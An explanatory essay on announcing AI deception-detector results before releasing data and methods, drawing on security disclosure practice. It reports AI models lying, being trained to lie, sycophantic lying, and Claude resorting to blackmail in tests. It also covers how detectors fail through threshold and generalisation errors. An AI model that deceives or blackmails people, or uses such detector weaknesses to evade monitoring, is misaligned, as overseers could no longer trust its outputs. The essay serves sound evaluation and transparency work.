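# Announcing AI Safety Results Before the Data and Methods Are Published

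## What it means to announce a safety result before its evidence

An early claim is a public statement of a research result made before the data and methods behind it are available. In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, such a claim may concern a failure detector, a tool that flags wrong, deceptive or unsafe output or behaviour from an AI system. The team behind the tool publishes an accuracy figure and either promises to release the evidence later or gives no release date.

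*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, concludes that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. It lists five types of safety claim and the material a reader would need to evaluate each. To evaluate a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, for example, a reader needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the procedure for judging answers and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions to raters. The paper's ratings are based on published transparency indices and its authors' judgement, not on a count of papers.

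### What a failure detector does

Some detectors look for errors that anyone can confirm afterwards. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes one that the university's researchers built to help lawyers catch court citations that a language model has invented. A lawyer who doubts a flag can look up the case.

Deception is harder to label, because the same false sentence may be a lie or an honest mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Other researchers look only for lying, where a model states something it believes to be false. Under either definition, the correct label depends on what the model believes or intends, which nobody can observe directly.

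Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors. One is a second language model that receives the transcript, including the first model's written reasoning, and rates how confident it is, from 0 to 10, that the answer is a lie. A rating of 8 or more counts as a flag. Another is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the first model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. To train a probe, researchers prompt a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, record its activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two apart.

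The probe then scores each new answer and flags those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that their probes would flag 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless instructions.

Two rates describe the result. The detection rate is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false alarm rate, because a tool that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Users usually care about the tool's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common failures are among the outputs being checked.

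### An invented example

Suppose a small team announces a detector of deceptive answers. The team reports that the detector flagged 95 of 100 deceptive answers (95%) and 6 of 300 honest ones (a 2% false alarm rate). It promises to publish the data and the design in six months. Until then, the public has only the reported rates and sample sizes.

### What an outsider needs in order to check the figure

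The promise covers the detector's validation data and design. Validation data are the labelled examples on which a team measured its detector's accuracy, here the 400 answers and their labels. Design includes the detector's architecture (the kind of classifier and what it takes as input), training and threshold. Outsiders need only part of this material for some checks.

| Material | What an outsider can check with it |
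|---|---|
| The 400 answers, their labels and the detector's flag on each | Whether the two percentages follow from the team's own results |
| The prompts behind the answers and the rules for labelling | Whether the "deceptive" answers are deceptive |
| The threshold and the procedure that produced it | Whether the team set the cut-off as it says, and before it saw the results |
| The training examples | Whether the detector had already met some of the test answers |
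| The working tool | Whether the rates hold on new answers |

The information in the table's first row is enough for a reader to recompute the 95% and the 2%. The reader doesn't need to know whether the tool is a probe or a second language model, so architecture matters least for this purpose. But recomputing the figures is a weak check, because the later rows cover most of the ways a detector's figures can go wrong.

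Labels are one of them. Cooney and colleagues examined a published test set in which models face pressure to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. When they ran an automated checker on the answers of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. The checker makes mistakes too, and Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the errors affect later results. In another team's version of the same test, the checker marked only one label as outright wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. Label quality evidently varies a good deal between data sets that look similar from outside, and a reader of the invented announcement can't tell how good the team's labels are.

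Some labels are open to dispute even when no one has made a mistake. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that plays a deceptive character on instruction is deceiving anyone or only following the instruction. They raise the same doubt about a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, which may only be a reflex. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere. To judge such cases, an outsider needs the prompts as well as the answers labeled "deceptive".

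The choice of threshold alone can change a headline figure. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. They described averaging the probe's values over each answer, then choosing a threshold that 1% of harmless answers would exceed. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code instead set the threshold using the pooled values of individual tokens (word fragments) from all the harmless answers. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one of the test sets from 96% to 73.2%. The discrepancy was visible in the code, but anyone who had only the deceptive answers and the probe's flags would have calculated 96% again.

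A detector's score also depends on which kind of deception the team tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.3 70B that scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind of data they were trained on. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance level. Probes trained on other kinds of data failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and one probe fell to about 0.28 outside its own domain, far worse than chance. Cooney and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy for one type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so 0.5 is again chance level. The second language model did better,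 at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that showed in the written reasoning, which that detector could read.

"95% of deceptive answers" means 95% of the deceptive answers in one collection, and readers would learn more from a short description of that collection than from a more precise percentage.

Even a full release by the team may not be enough for outsiders to check the result. A probe needs the internal activations of the model under test, and for a closed commercial model only the developer can supply them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied what an outside checker receives and measured how well the checker could spot lies by four large language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. Companies resist giving this access because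 it can expose trade secrets and private information.

### Reporting a flaw and announcing a tool

People use the word "disclosure" for two acts that have little in common beyond a period of secrecy.

Security researchers who find a flaw in somebody else's system have a settled practice called coordinated disclosure. They first privately tell those who can fix the flaw, then publish on an agreed or announced schedule. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the roles. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor is the organisation whose product has it, and the coordinator, if there is one, is a neutral body that passes reports between them. The vendor or the coordinator validates the report. The vendor then prepares a fix, the parties publish the flaw and the remedy, and users install it. Until publication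 the details are under embargo, which means they are withheld from the public until a set date or a named event. Many finders set an embargo of 90 days.

The embargo protects users, because publicising a flaw before there is a remedy helps attackers for as long as users have no defence. It also filters out mistakes. If the finder is wrong, the vendor will fail to reproduce the flaw, and the matter can end there without becoming public.

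A team that announces its own tool or finding reverses the order used in security disclosure. The public hears the result first, and validation comes later, if at all. No vendor has both a motive and the means to check the result in private, because the team made the tool or finding itself. Partnership on AI, which has collected views on how AI researchers should publish, identifies a related difficulty in applying the security practice to AI, which is that it is often unclear whom to notify. For example, the ability to make realistic fake video has no owner to notify, as a software bug does, because it exploits a weakness in human eyesight.

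The secrecy also may not protect anyone but the team. Partnership on AI lists, as one risk of restrained publication, that a company will claim its restrictive release policy is about responsibility when it is really protecting its intellectual property. A team can have honest reasons to hold back test data or code, but keeping the 400 answers from users of the hypothetical detector doesn't make them safer. A team that uses the language of coordinated disclosure for its own product should be able to say who would be harmed if it published today.

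If the team also announces that its detector caught a particular company's model deceiving users, it is both making an early claim about the detector and reporting a flaw in the model. In this case the team does have someone to tell first, because the company can examine the flagged conversations privately, whether or not the team releases the detector's design.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

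A team may announce early partly to get credit. Partnership on AI describes a researcher who holds back a discovery for fear of misuse and loses recognition because there was no way to register the insight without publishing the work in full. A competitor may also use the delay to launch something similar. An early announcement establishes the team's claim to the result and can attract money to finish the work. The team may also want to protect the public. If models already in use deceive people in a way that the detector can catch, six months of silence could leave those people exposed. The risk is that the team ties its name to a number before outsiders can check it for mistakes.

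Users face a different risk because they may act on the flags. In a related market, Workado advertised its tool for telling AI-written text from human writing as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained only for academic writing, although the company had mentioned blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Accuracy barely better than a coin toss could have had serious consequences for students or employees whose text the tool flagged.

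The case ended in a settlement, and Mondaq, a legal news site, dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The FTC's published terms allow Workado to make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado and does not require it to publish anything. Still, it is sensible to hold the invented team to the same standard. The team can meet it while promising to release its data in six months, but only if it already has the data.

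When an announcement names a developer's models, the developer may learn of a real problem sooner, but may also face an accusation it cannot examine. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar matters to the ordinary release of Llama 3.3 70B, and the model falsely confessed on 4 of them. A detector built on such self-reports would wrongly flag this model, and without the transcripts and the method, its developer could do little except deny the result.

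An early announcement gives other researchers a hint that an approach works, which may be useful. But they cannot build on it, and they may spend months trying to reproduce a result that depends on a withheld detail. Teams that wait until their evidence is ready can also lose attention and funding to teams that announce early. Errors also go uncorrected for longer. The flawed threshold behind the 96% figure was found the year after publication, when another group rebuilt the probe and could compare it with the original code.

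## Deciding what to withhold and when to release it

The invented team has promised to release its validation data and its detector's design in six months. A single date is easy to announce, but the same reason for secrecy rarely applies to all the material. A planned patent application may justify withholding the design for a while, but not the 400 test answers. The team should ask why each item is secret and what would end the need for secrecy.

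Partnership on AI lists several ways to time a release. A team can wait until protective measures are in place, publish in stages, wait for an outside event (such as another group coming close to the same result), or commit to a publication date in advance. It can also set a date to reconsider the decision, which doesn't commit it to publishing.

### Reasons for withholding and what ends them

Suppose that some of the 100 deceptive answers came from a commercial model that people use every day, and that the team's prompts reliably make it deceive. The team has good reason to withhold the prompts, the transcripts and perhaps the model's name until the developer fixes the flaw. Meanwhile, it can publish the detection rate, the labelling rules and the detector's design. Some developers never fix such flaws, so the team also needs a fallback date for releasing the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's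 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body of AI developers, allows wider sharing of a specific vulnerability once the developer has patched it or after a preset time, for example 12 months.

Other details stay dangerous whatever happens to any one model. A test of whether models lie about hazardous knowledge may contain questions about pathogens, and a detector's code may help people evade the detector. In 2019, OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by its GPT-2 language model, a rate it considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. It acknowledged that the release would help adversaries avoid detection, but published anyway to help other researchers. A team could instead withhold the hazardous questions or the trained detector and publish a small, edited sample of the data. It no longer has a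 reason to withhold them once a countermeasure exists, or once the same details are available elsewhere and secrecy no longer protects anyone.

Publishing a test set can spoil it. Developers may train on the 400 prompts, either deliberately or because they collect them from the web with other data. A model trained this way might answer those prompts honestly but still deceive people elsewhere. This is a reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but not the labelling rules, the threshold or the names of the models. The team can also publish a sample. The Frontier Model Forum asks for one example question from each benchmark, but readers would need more than that here to judge the labels. Because the test set is useful only while it is secret, waiting will not make it safe to publish. The team has to write a second set for future tests and publish the first, on which its announced figures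 depend.

If the answers come from conversations with real users, they may contain names or medical details. The team should withhold the passages that do, and privacy law may require it to. It can usually publish the label and the detector's flag for every answer, since these rarely identify anyone. Delaying release doesn't solve the problem, because a user's medical history is still private six months later. The team can release the passages once the users consent, or once it has removed the identifying details and checked that nobody can recover them. If neither is possible, it should say that it will never publish those passages.

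A team may withhold its design, and sometimes its training data, to protect a patent or a trade secret. In many countries an inventor who publishes before filing a patent application loses the right to the patent, so the team can withhold its design until it files but has no patent reason to do so afterwards. A trade secret is legally protected only while its owner keeps it secret, so this reason for withholding the design has no end date. A team that plans to sell its detector may never want to release the design, in which case it shouldn't promise to. It can instead offer outsiders a hosted version of the tool, and it can still publish the 400 answers.

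Some journals restrict what authors may publicise before a paper appears, and researchers also fear that a rival will use their data to publish first. These reasons can justify withholding the manuscript and, for a while, the data, but they no longer apply once the journal publishes or rejects the paper. Peer review can take a long time, so a team should also set a latest release date. The invented team has a weaker case than most for withholding, because it has already made its main result public. Journal and conference rules can also encourage openness. Partnership on AI describes a conference that rejects a paper because its authors withheld training data they thought it irresponsible to publish.

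An embargo can also end through a leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) later. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. A team should decide in advance what it will publish if its secret material gets out, because that is when explanations and labelling rules are most useful to readers.

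### Three tiers from biology

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its guidance for tests of whether AI systems could help someone create a biological threat. The Forum drew on discussions among experts and describes the guidance as its member firms' preliminary thinking. The guidance aims to keep reports from giving away harmful information or alerting malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked. It sorts a report's contents into three tiers, and some items may move to a more private tier if the results turn out to be hazardous.

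| Tier | Who receives it | Items that normally stay in the tier | Items that may move, depending on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' expertise, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, outline of any enhancements to the model |
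| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

A threat model here is an account of who might cause harm and how. Enhancements are additions, such as extra training, that bring out more of a model's abilities. Many of the experts wanted these published, but the group did not agree enough to put them in the first tier.

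The public tier suits a failure detector well, but the invented announcement gives only rates and sample sizes, which is less than the tier includes. Under the guidance, the team would also name the models, show example tasks, state the study's limitations and explain its analysis in enough detail for readers to assess the figures. For a detector, that explanation includes how the team chose the threshold. A team can't justify secrecy by citing the tiers if it leaves out most of what they make public.

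The private tier fits the 400 answers less well. Because they are a private dataset, it would restrict them to developers, evaluators and national-security bodies. That makes sense for questions about pathogens, but most deceptive answers are probably more like a chatbot falsely claiming to have finished a task, which would not help a terrorist. The team could keep any hazardous answers private and publish the rest. The guidance also gives "proprietary concerns" as one reason to keep training data private, which protects the data's owner rather than the public.

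The guidance is to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem, but not to name one whose exploitable flaw could significantly increase biological risk. The case for naming a chatbot that deceives its users is stronger, at least once the developer has had time to respond, because users who know about the deception can check its answers.

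Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because such a claim involves little hazardous detail and outsiders need to be able to check it. "Our detector catches 95% of deceptive answers" is also a reassurance, so developers should by default be more open about a detector than about biology. While the detector is in use, it seems reasonable for the team to withhold the five deceptive answers that the detector missed, since they could show someone how to train a model to get past it, provided the team describes what kind of lies they were.

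### Safety research that stays inside laboratories

A laboratory can avoid these decisions by announcing nothing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much safety research goes unpublished, so both sides of the debate rely largely on anecdotes.

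Those who defend withholding point out that safety research can do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models do what people want. It then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and the profits paid for more powerful models. Attackers can also learn from research on how safeguards fail. Critics reply that a laboratory can share such findings with other developers and vetted researchers without putting them on the web, as in the Forum's second tier. And if only some details are dangerous, the laboratory needs a different reason to withhold the rest.

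Publishing can also penalise honest companies. When Anthropic reported tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail, some observers complained that the press vilified Claude, even though few other companies were publishing such tests. A company that expects bad headlines may stop looking for failures. This problem mainly affects whoever publishes first, and a rule requiring every large developer to report its results would reduce it.

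The argument for openness is that a safety method protects only the models whose developers know about it. If one laboratory keeps a good deception detector to itself, its competitors release models without one, and outside researchers spend money rediscovering it. Something similar seems to happen with self-driving cars. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found that the companies are reluctant to share crash data partly because safety knowledge gives them a competitive edge.

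Defenders of the laboratories answer that ideas spread informally, that most unpublished results are minor or would take too long to write up, and that independent rediscovery is a useful check on the original work. These arguments have some merit, but informal talk may not reach laboratories in other countries, and a rediscovery confirms the first result only if someone can compare the two.

The case for secrecy supports withholding particular details for a stated time, but not whole results. It is even weaker after a team announces a result, because the team, unlike a laboratory that has said nothing, is asking people to rely on its findings. The invented team has asked the public to believe its 95%.

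### What California requires of a redacted safety document

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they deploy a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

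A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The permitted grounds cover most of the reasons for withholding a detector's data, but they don't include keeping a test set fresh or waiting for a journal. A developer could perhaps call its test set a trade secret. The redaction clause sets no deadline for releasing the hidden text and doesn't require the developer to show anyone the full copy, although an investigator could presumably ask for it.

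The law also forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that cited a deception detector as protection against losing control of its model might have to defend the detector's accuracy figure under this rule.

The law doesn't cover a small team with a detector, but the team could copy the method with almost no effort. For each item it withholds, the team would keep the original unchanged and publish a line on what kind of material it is and why it is secret. The team would have to add the release date itself.

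### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's 1.5 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It promised to discuss this strategy publicly again in six months, but not to release anything it had withheld. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

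OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model drew both criticism and support. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they release.

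In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and adopted what it called staged release, using each model's reception to inform its decision about the next. It also published a large collection of text from all four sizes of the model, including the two it was still withholding, so that outsiders could study the output and build detectors for it. Four research organisations received access to the larger models under formal agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that these agreements took extensive negotiation.

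By August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on its six-month schedule, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results from what OpenAI had already published.

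OpenAI released the full model, with code and weights, in November, nine months after the announcement, a decision influenced by its partners' research. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, but we can't tell whether that was because the delay worked or because the danger was always small. The episode does show that an embargo on a reproducible result lasts only as long as other people choose to respect it.

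### AlphaFold 3, 2024

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues), published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, described an AI system that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and drugs. With the paper, the researchers, at Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, supplied pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run) and a web server for non-commercial use, but not the code or the weights.

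Within a week, researchers had organised a protest. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues told *Nature*'s editors in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The server allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for such molecules were among the paper's central claims. Hosted access can replace data only if outsiders can use it to test the claim at a reasonable speed. If the invented team offered its detector under the same daily limit, an outsider would need 40 days to run 400 answers.

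*Nature* and the company gave different reasons for withholding the code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity, and accepts alternatives such as pseudocode. According to a *Nature* news report that Human Progress reposted, the company said it offered a server to balance research access against its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. The reason for withholding code affects how long it would be withheld. A biosecurity concern would last until someone had assessed or reduced the risk, while a commercial one could last as long as the product made money.

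After the letter had gathered more than 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* carries an update dated 11 November 2024 announcing that release, about six months after the paper. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. The company had kept its promise, which covered only academic use. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that an outside group had meanwhile begun rebuilding the system from the pseudocode. Its version, OpenFold3, came out in October 2025, nearly a year after the official code.

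OpenAI set a date only for further discussion and ended up releasing the full model. The AlphaFold developers at first set no date, but under pressure they committed to releasing specific items to a particular group of users by a deadline. Their second promise is the better model for an early claim because outsiders could tell whether they had kept it. Wankowicz and colleagues considered the amount of disclosure unacceptable for a scientific paper but conceded that it was acceptable for an announcement on a company website. An early claim can be legitimate on those terms if the team doesn't present it as a finding that others have checked.

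### A release plan for the invented detector

The plan below assumes that the team is preparing its announcement and that all the complications above apply. The six months start on the day of the announcement. Each item includes a consequence for missing its date, because the team could otherwise let the date pass without penalty.

| Item | Reason for withholding | Release date or event | If the date is missed |
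|---|---|---|---|
| The label and the detector's flag for each of the 400 answers | None | With the announcement | The team postpones the announcement |
| Labelling rules, threshold and how the team chose it, limitations, and models tested (except one with an unfixed flaw) | None | With the announcement | The team postpones the announcement |
| A sample of 10 deceptive and 30 honest answers, with prompts | None, if the team picks them at random from answers free of personal or hazardous detail | With the announcement | The team postpones the announcement |
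| The remaining answers and prompts | The team is still using them as a test set | When a second test set is ready, and within six months | The team withdraws the 95% and 2% figures until it publishes the answers |
| Passages that identify real users | Personal data | When the users consent or the team has removed the identifying details | After six months, the team declares the passages permanently private and asks outside reviewers to check them in confidence |
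| Name of a model with an unfixed flaw, and the prompts that expose it | Risk to the model's users | When the developer fixes the flaw, or after six months | The team explains the delay in public and sets one final date |
| Architecture, training examples and code | Planned patent application | When the team files the application, and within six months | The team states that the design is a trade secret and withdraws its promise to publish it |
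| Manuscript | Journal rules | On publication or rejection, and within six months | The team posts the manuscript online itself |

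## How security researchers time the release of a vulnerability

For most withheld items, the invented team's release plan sets an event that ends the secrecy and a latest date in case the event never happens. Security researchers learned to set latest dates after relying on the event alone. Project Zero is Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to release details. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that vendors left some flaws unfixed. The team now states a deadline in its first message to the vendor.

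### From private report to technical details

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor and says when the details will become public. A finder who can't reach the vendor can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Vendors and coordinators commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*.

Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC's staff check the information and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt. If the vendor never answers, they try to warn other companies that use the vendor's code, send the vendor a reminder, and publish anyway.

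While the vendor develops and tests a fix, knowledge of the vulnerability has to stay within a small group. CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about how small that group should be. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows advance notice to anyone CERT/CC trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. Project Zero by default refuses third parties' requests for advance notice, because it has seen early sharing cause leaks and slow down patches.

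CERT/CC typically sends the vendor and the finder a draft advisory one or two weeks before publication. On the agreed date they publish advisories that explain the flaw and how to install the patch or reduce the risk. If the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement too.

The technical details, which may include code that demonstrates the flaw, can appear with the advisory or later. Users need the advisory to protect themselves, and other researchers need the details to check that the flaw existed and that the patch works. If the details come later, the public has to take the finder's word until then, as it does when an AI safety result is announced before its data and methods are published.

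CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it is first reported, whether or not a patch exists. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It calls 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and says a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. People who report a flaw to CERT/CC accept its decisions about its own publications but can still publish on their own at any time.

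The international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), is for vendors. It gives guidelines on receiving reports and publishing information about fixes, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what vendors do between those two steps. Researchers who want a disclosure deadline usually take one from a policy such as CERT/CC's or Project Zero's.

### Project Zero's 90+30 rule

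From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave a vendor 90 days to make a patch available. If the vendor did, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that patches on day 47, with the details published on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published on day 90. A vendor that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period, and the team then published the details on day 120. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

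The team added the 30 days because vendors worried that it was publishing details before most users had installed the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days*. Separating the two periods also let the team press vendors on each one.

Deadlines seem to have worked. By July 2025, Project Zero had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. The team made exceptions in ten cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it published after 216 days.

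Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws, which looks reckless, by pointing to the work attackers would still have to do. Its reports usually cover only one of the several flaws an attacker must combine, so turning a report into a working attack takes skill and time. The team argued that attackers who have both could find other flaws without its help.

### A first notice with no technical detail

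On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Tim Willis of Project Zero said the notices are mainly for companies that build a vendor's code into their own products. A chip maker may have a fix ready for months before phone makers include it in an update, and the phone makers may not know to ask for it.

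Project Zero's live list includes a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks. The calendar below shows the timeline if Apple ships a fix on 18 January.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | 0 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Apple |
| By 3 November 2026 | 4 | The public list names Apple, the product, the report date and the deadline |
| 18 January 2027 | 80 | Apple ships a fix |
| 28 January 2027 | 90 | The deadline passes |
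| 17 February 2027 | 110 | Project Zero publishes the technical details |

If Apple missed the deadline, the details would come out on 28 January. The calendar follows the 90+30 rule, which was in force when Apple received the report. Project Zero replaced that rule two weeks later. Under the new rule, the details of a flaw reported on 30 October would come out on 28 January even if Apple had fixed it.

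Willis expected the notices to draw attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers, since they contain nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaws. In a Hacker News thread on *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw replied that this may not hold for small open-source projects. Such a project might make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Anyone who has seen the notice can watch for the change that fixes the flaw and try to write an attack before users update.

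In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but feared that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. The team's live list lends some support to that concern, since 33 of the 44 open reports on 3 November 2026 were about Apple. But five of the six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed were in Google's own Android or Pixel phones. A fixed rule prevents the team from hiding Google's delays, although the team still chooses where to look for flaws.

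Project Zero has published the dates from the trial but apparently no evaluation, and the dates show no clear benefit. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors took no more than 90 days to fix 85% of the flaws that Project Zero reported. The share was about two-thirds for the listed flaws reported in the last seven months of 2025, and 80% (37 of 46) for those reported in 2026 whose deadline had passed by 3 November. The mix of vendors and products changed over these years, so the notices may still have helped. They were mainly meant to get fixes onto users' devices sooner, but the date when the first device received protection is unknown for 65 of the 94 resolved flaws on the two lists.

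### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

Long before this trial, other researchers had announced flaws before publishing the details, and they made much stronger claims than Project Zero does in its notices. In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to corrupt the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of computers.

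A DNS server that looks up a name attaches one of 65,536 possible numbers to its question and accepts the first answer that carries the same number. An attacker who guesses the number before the real answer arrives can send people to a fake site. Engineers had known this for years, but they believed that an attacker who failed would have to wait, often for hours, before the server asked again. Kaminsky realised that the attacker could request one nonexistent name after another, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request gave a new chance to guess, and one correct guess could redirect all of example.com.

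Kaminsky told a few specialists, and engineers from the main vendors met secretly at Microsoft in March. The vendors released patches together on 8 July. The patches made servers vary the port as well (a second number that a forged answer has to match), so an attacker had to guess among up to several billion combinations. Kaminsky announced the same day that the flaw was serious, but he withheld the method and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before his conference talk on 6 August.

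Some researchers suspected that Kaminsky was promoting an old problem as a new one. He then briefed two prominent doubters, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, by telephone, and both said publicly that the danger was real. Their word persuaded people because they had doubted him and had no stake in his talk. Anyone could also see that competing vendors had patched the same software on the same day, which they would hardly have done without a real problem to fix.

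The secret lasted 13 of the planned 29 days. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess. Ptacek's company, Matasano, then posted an explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down, but copies had already spread, and attack code appeared within days. Briefing a sceptic had made the claim credible, but it had also created another way for the secret to leak.

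### CTS Labs and AMD, 2018

On 13 March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli company, announced 13 flaws in AMD processors after giving AMD about a day's notice. The CTS Labs website had names and logos for the flaws but no technical details, and the company stated in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the firms it wrote about. On the same day, an investment firm that was betting against AMD's shares claimed in a report that the flaws would ruin AMD. Many security specialists suspected an attempt to manipulate the share price.

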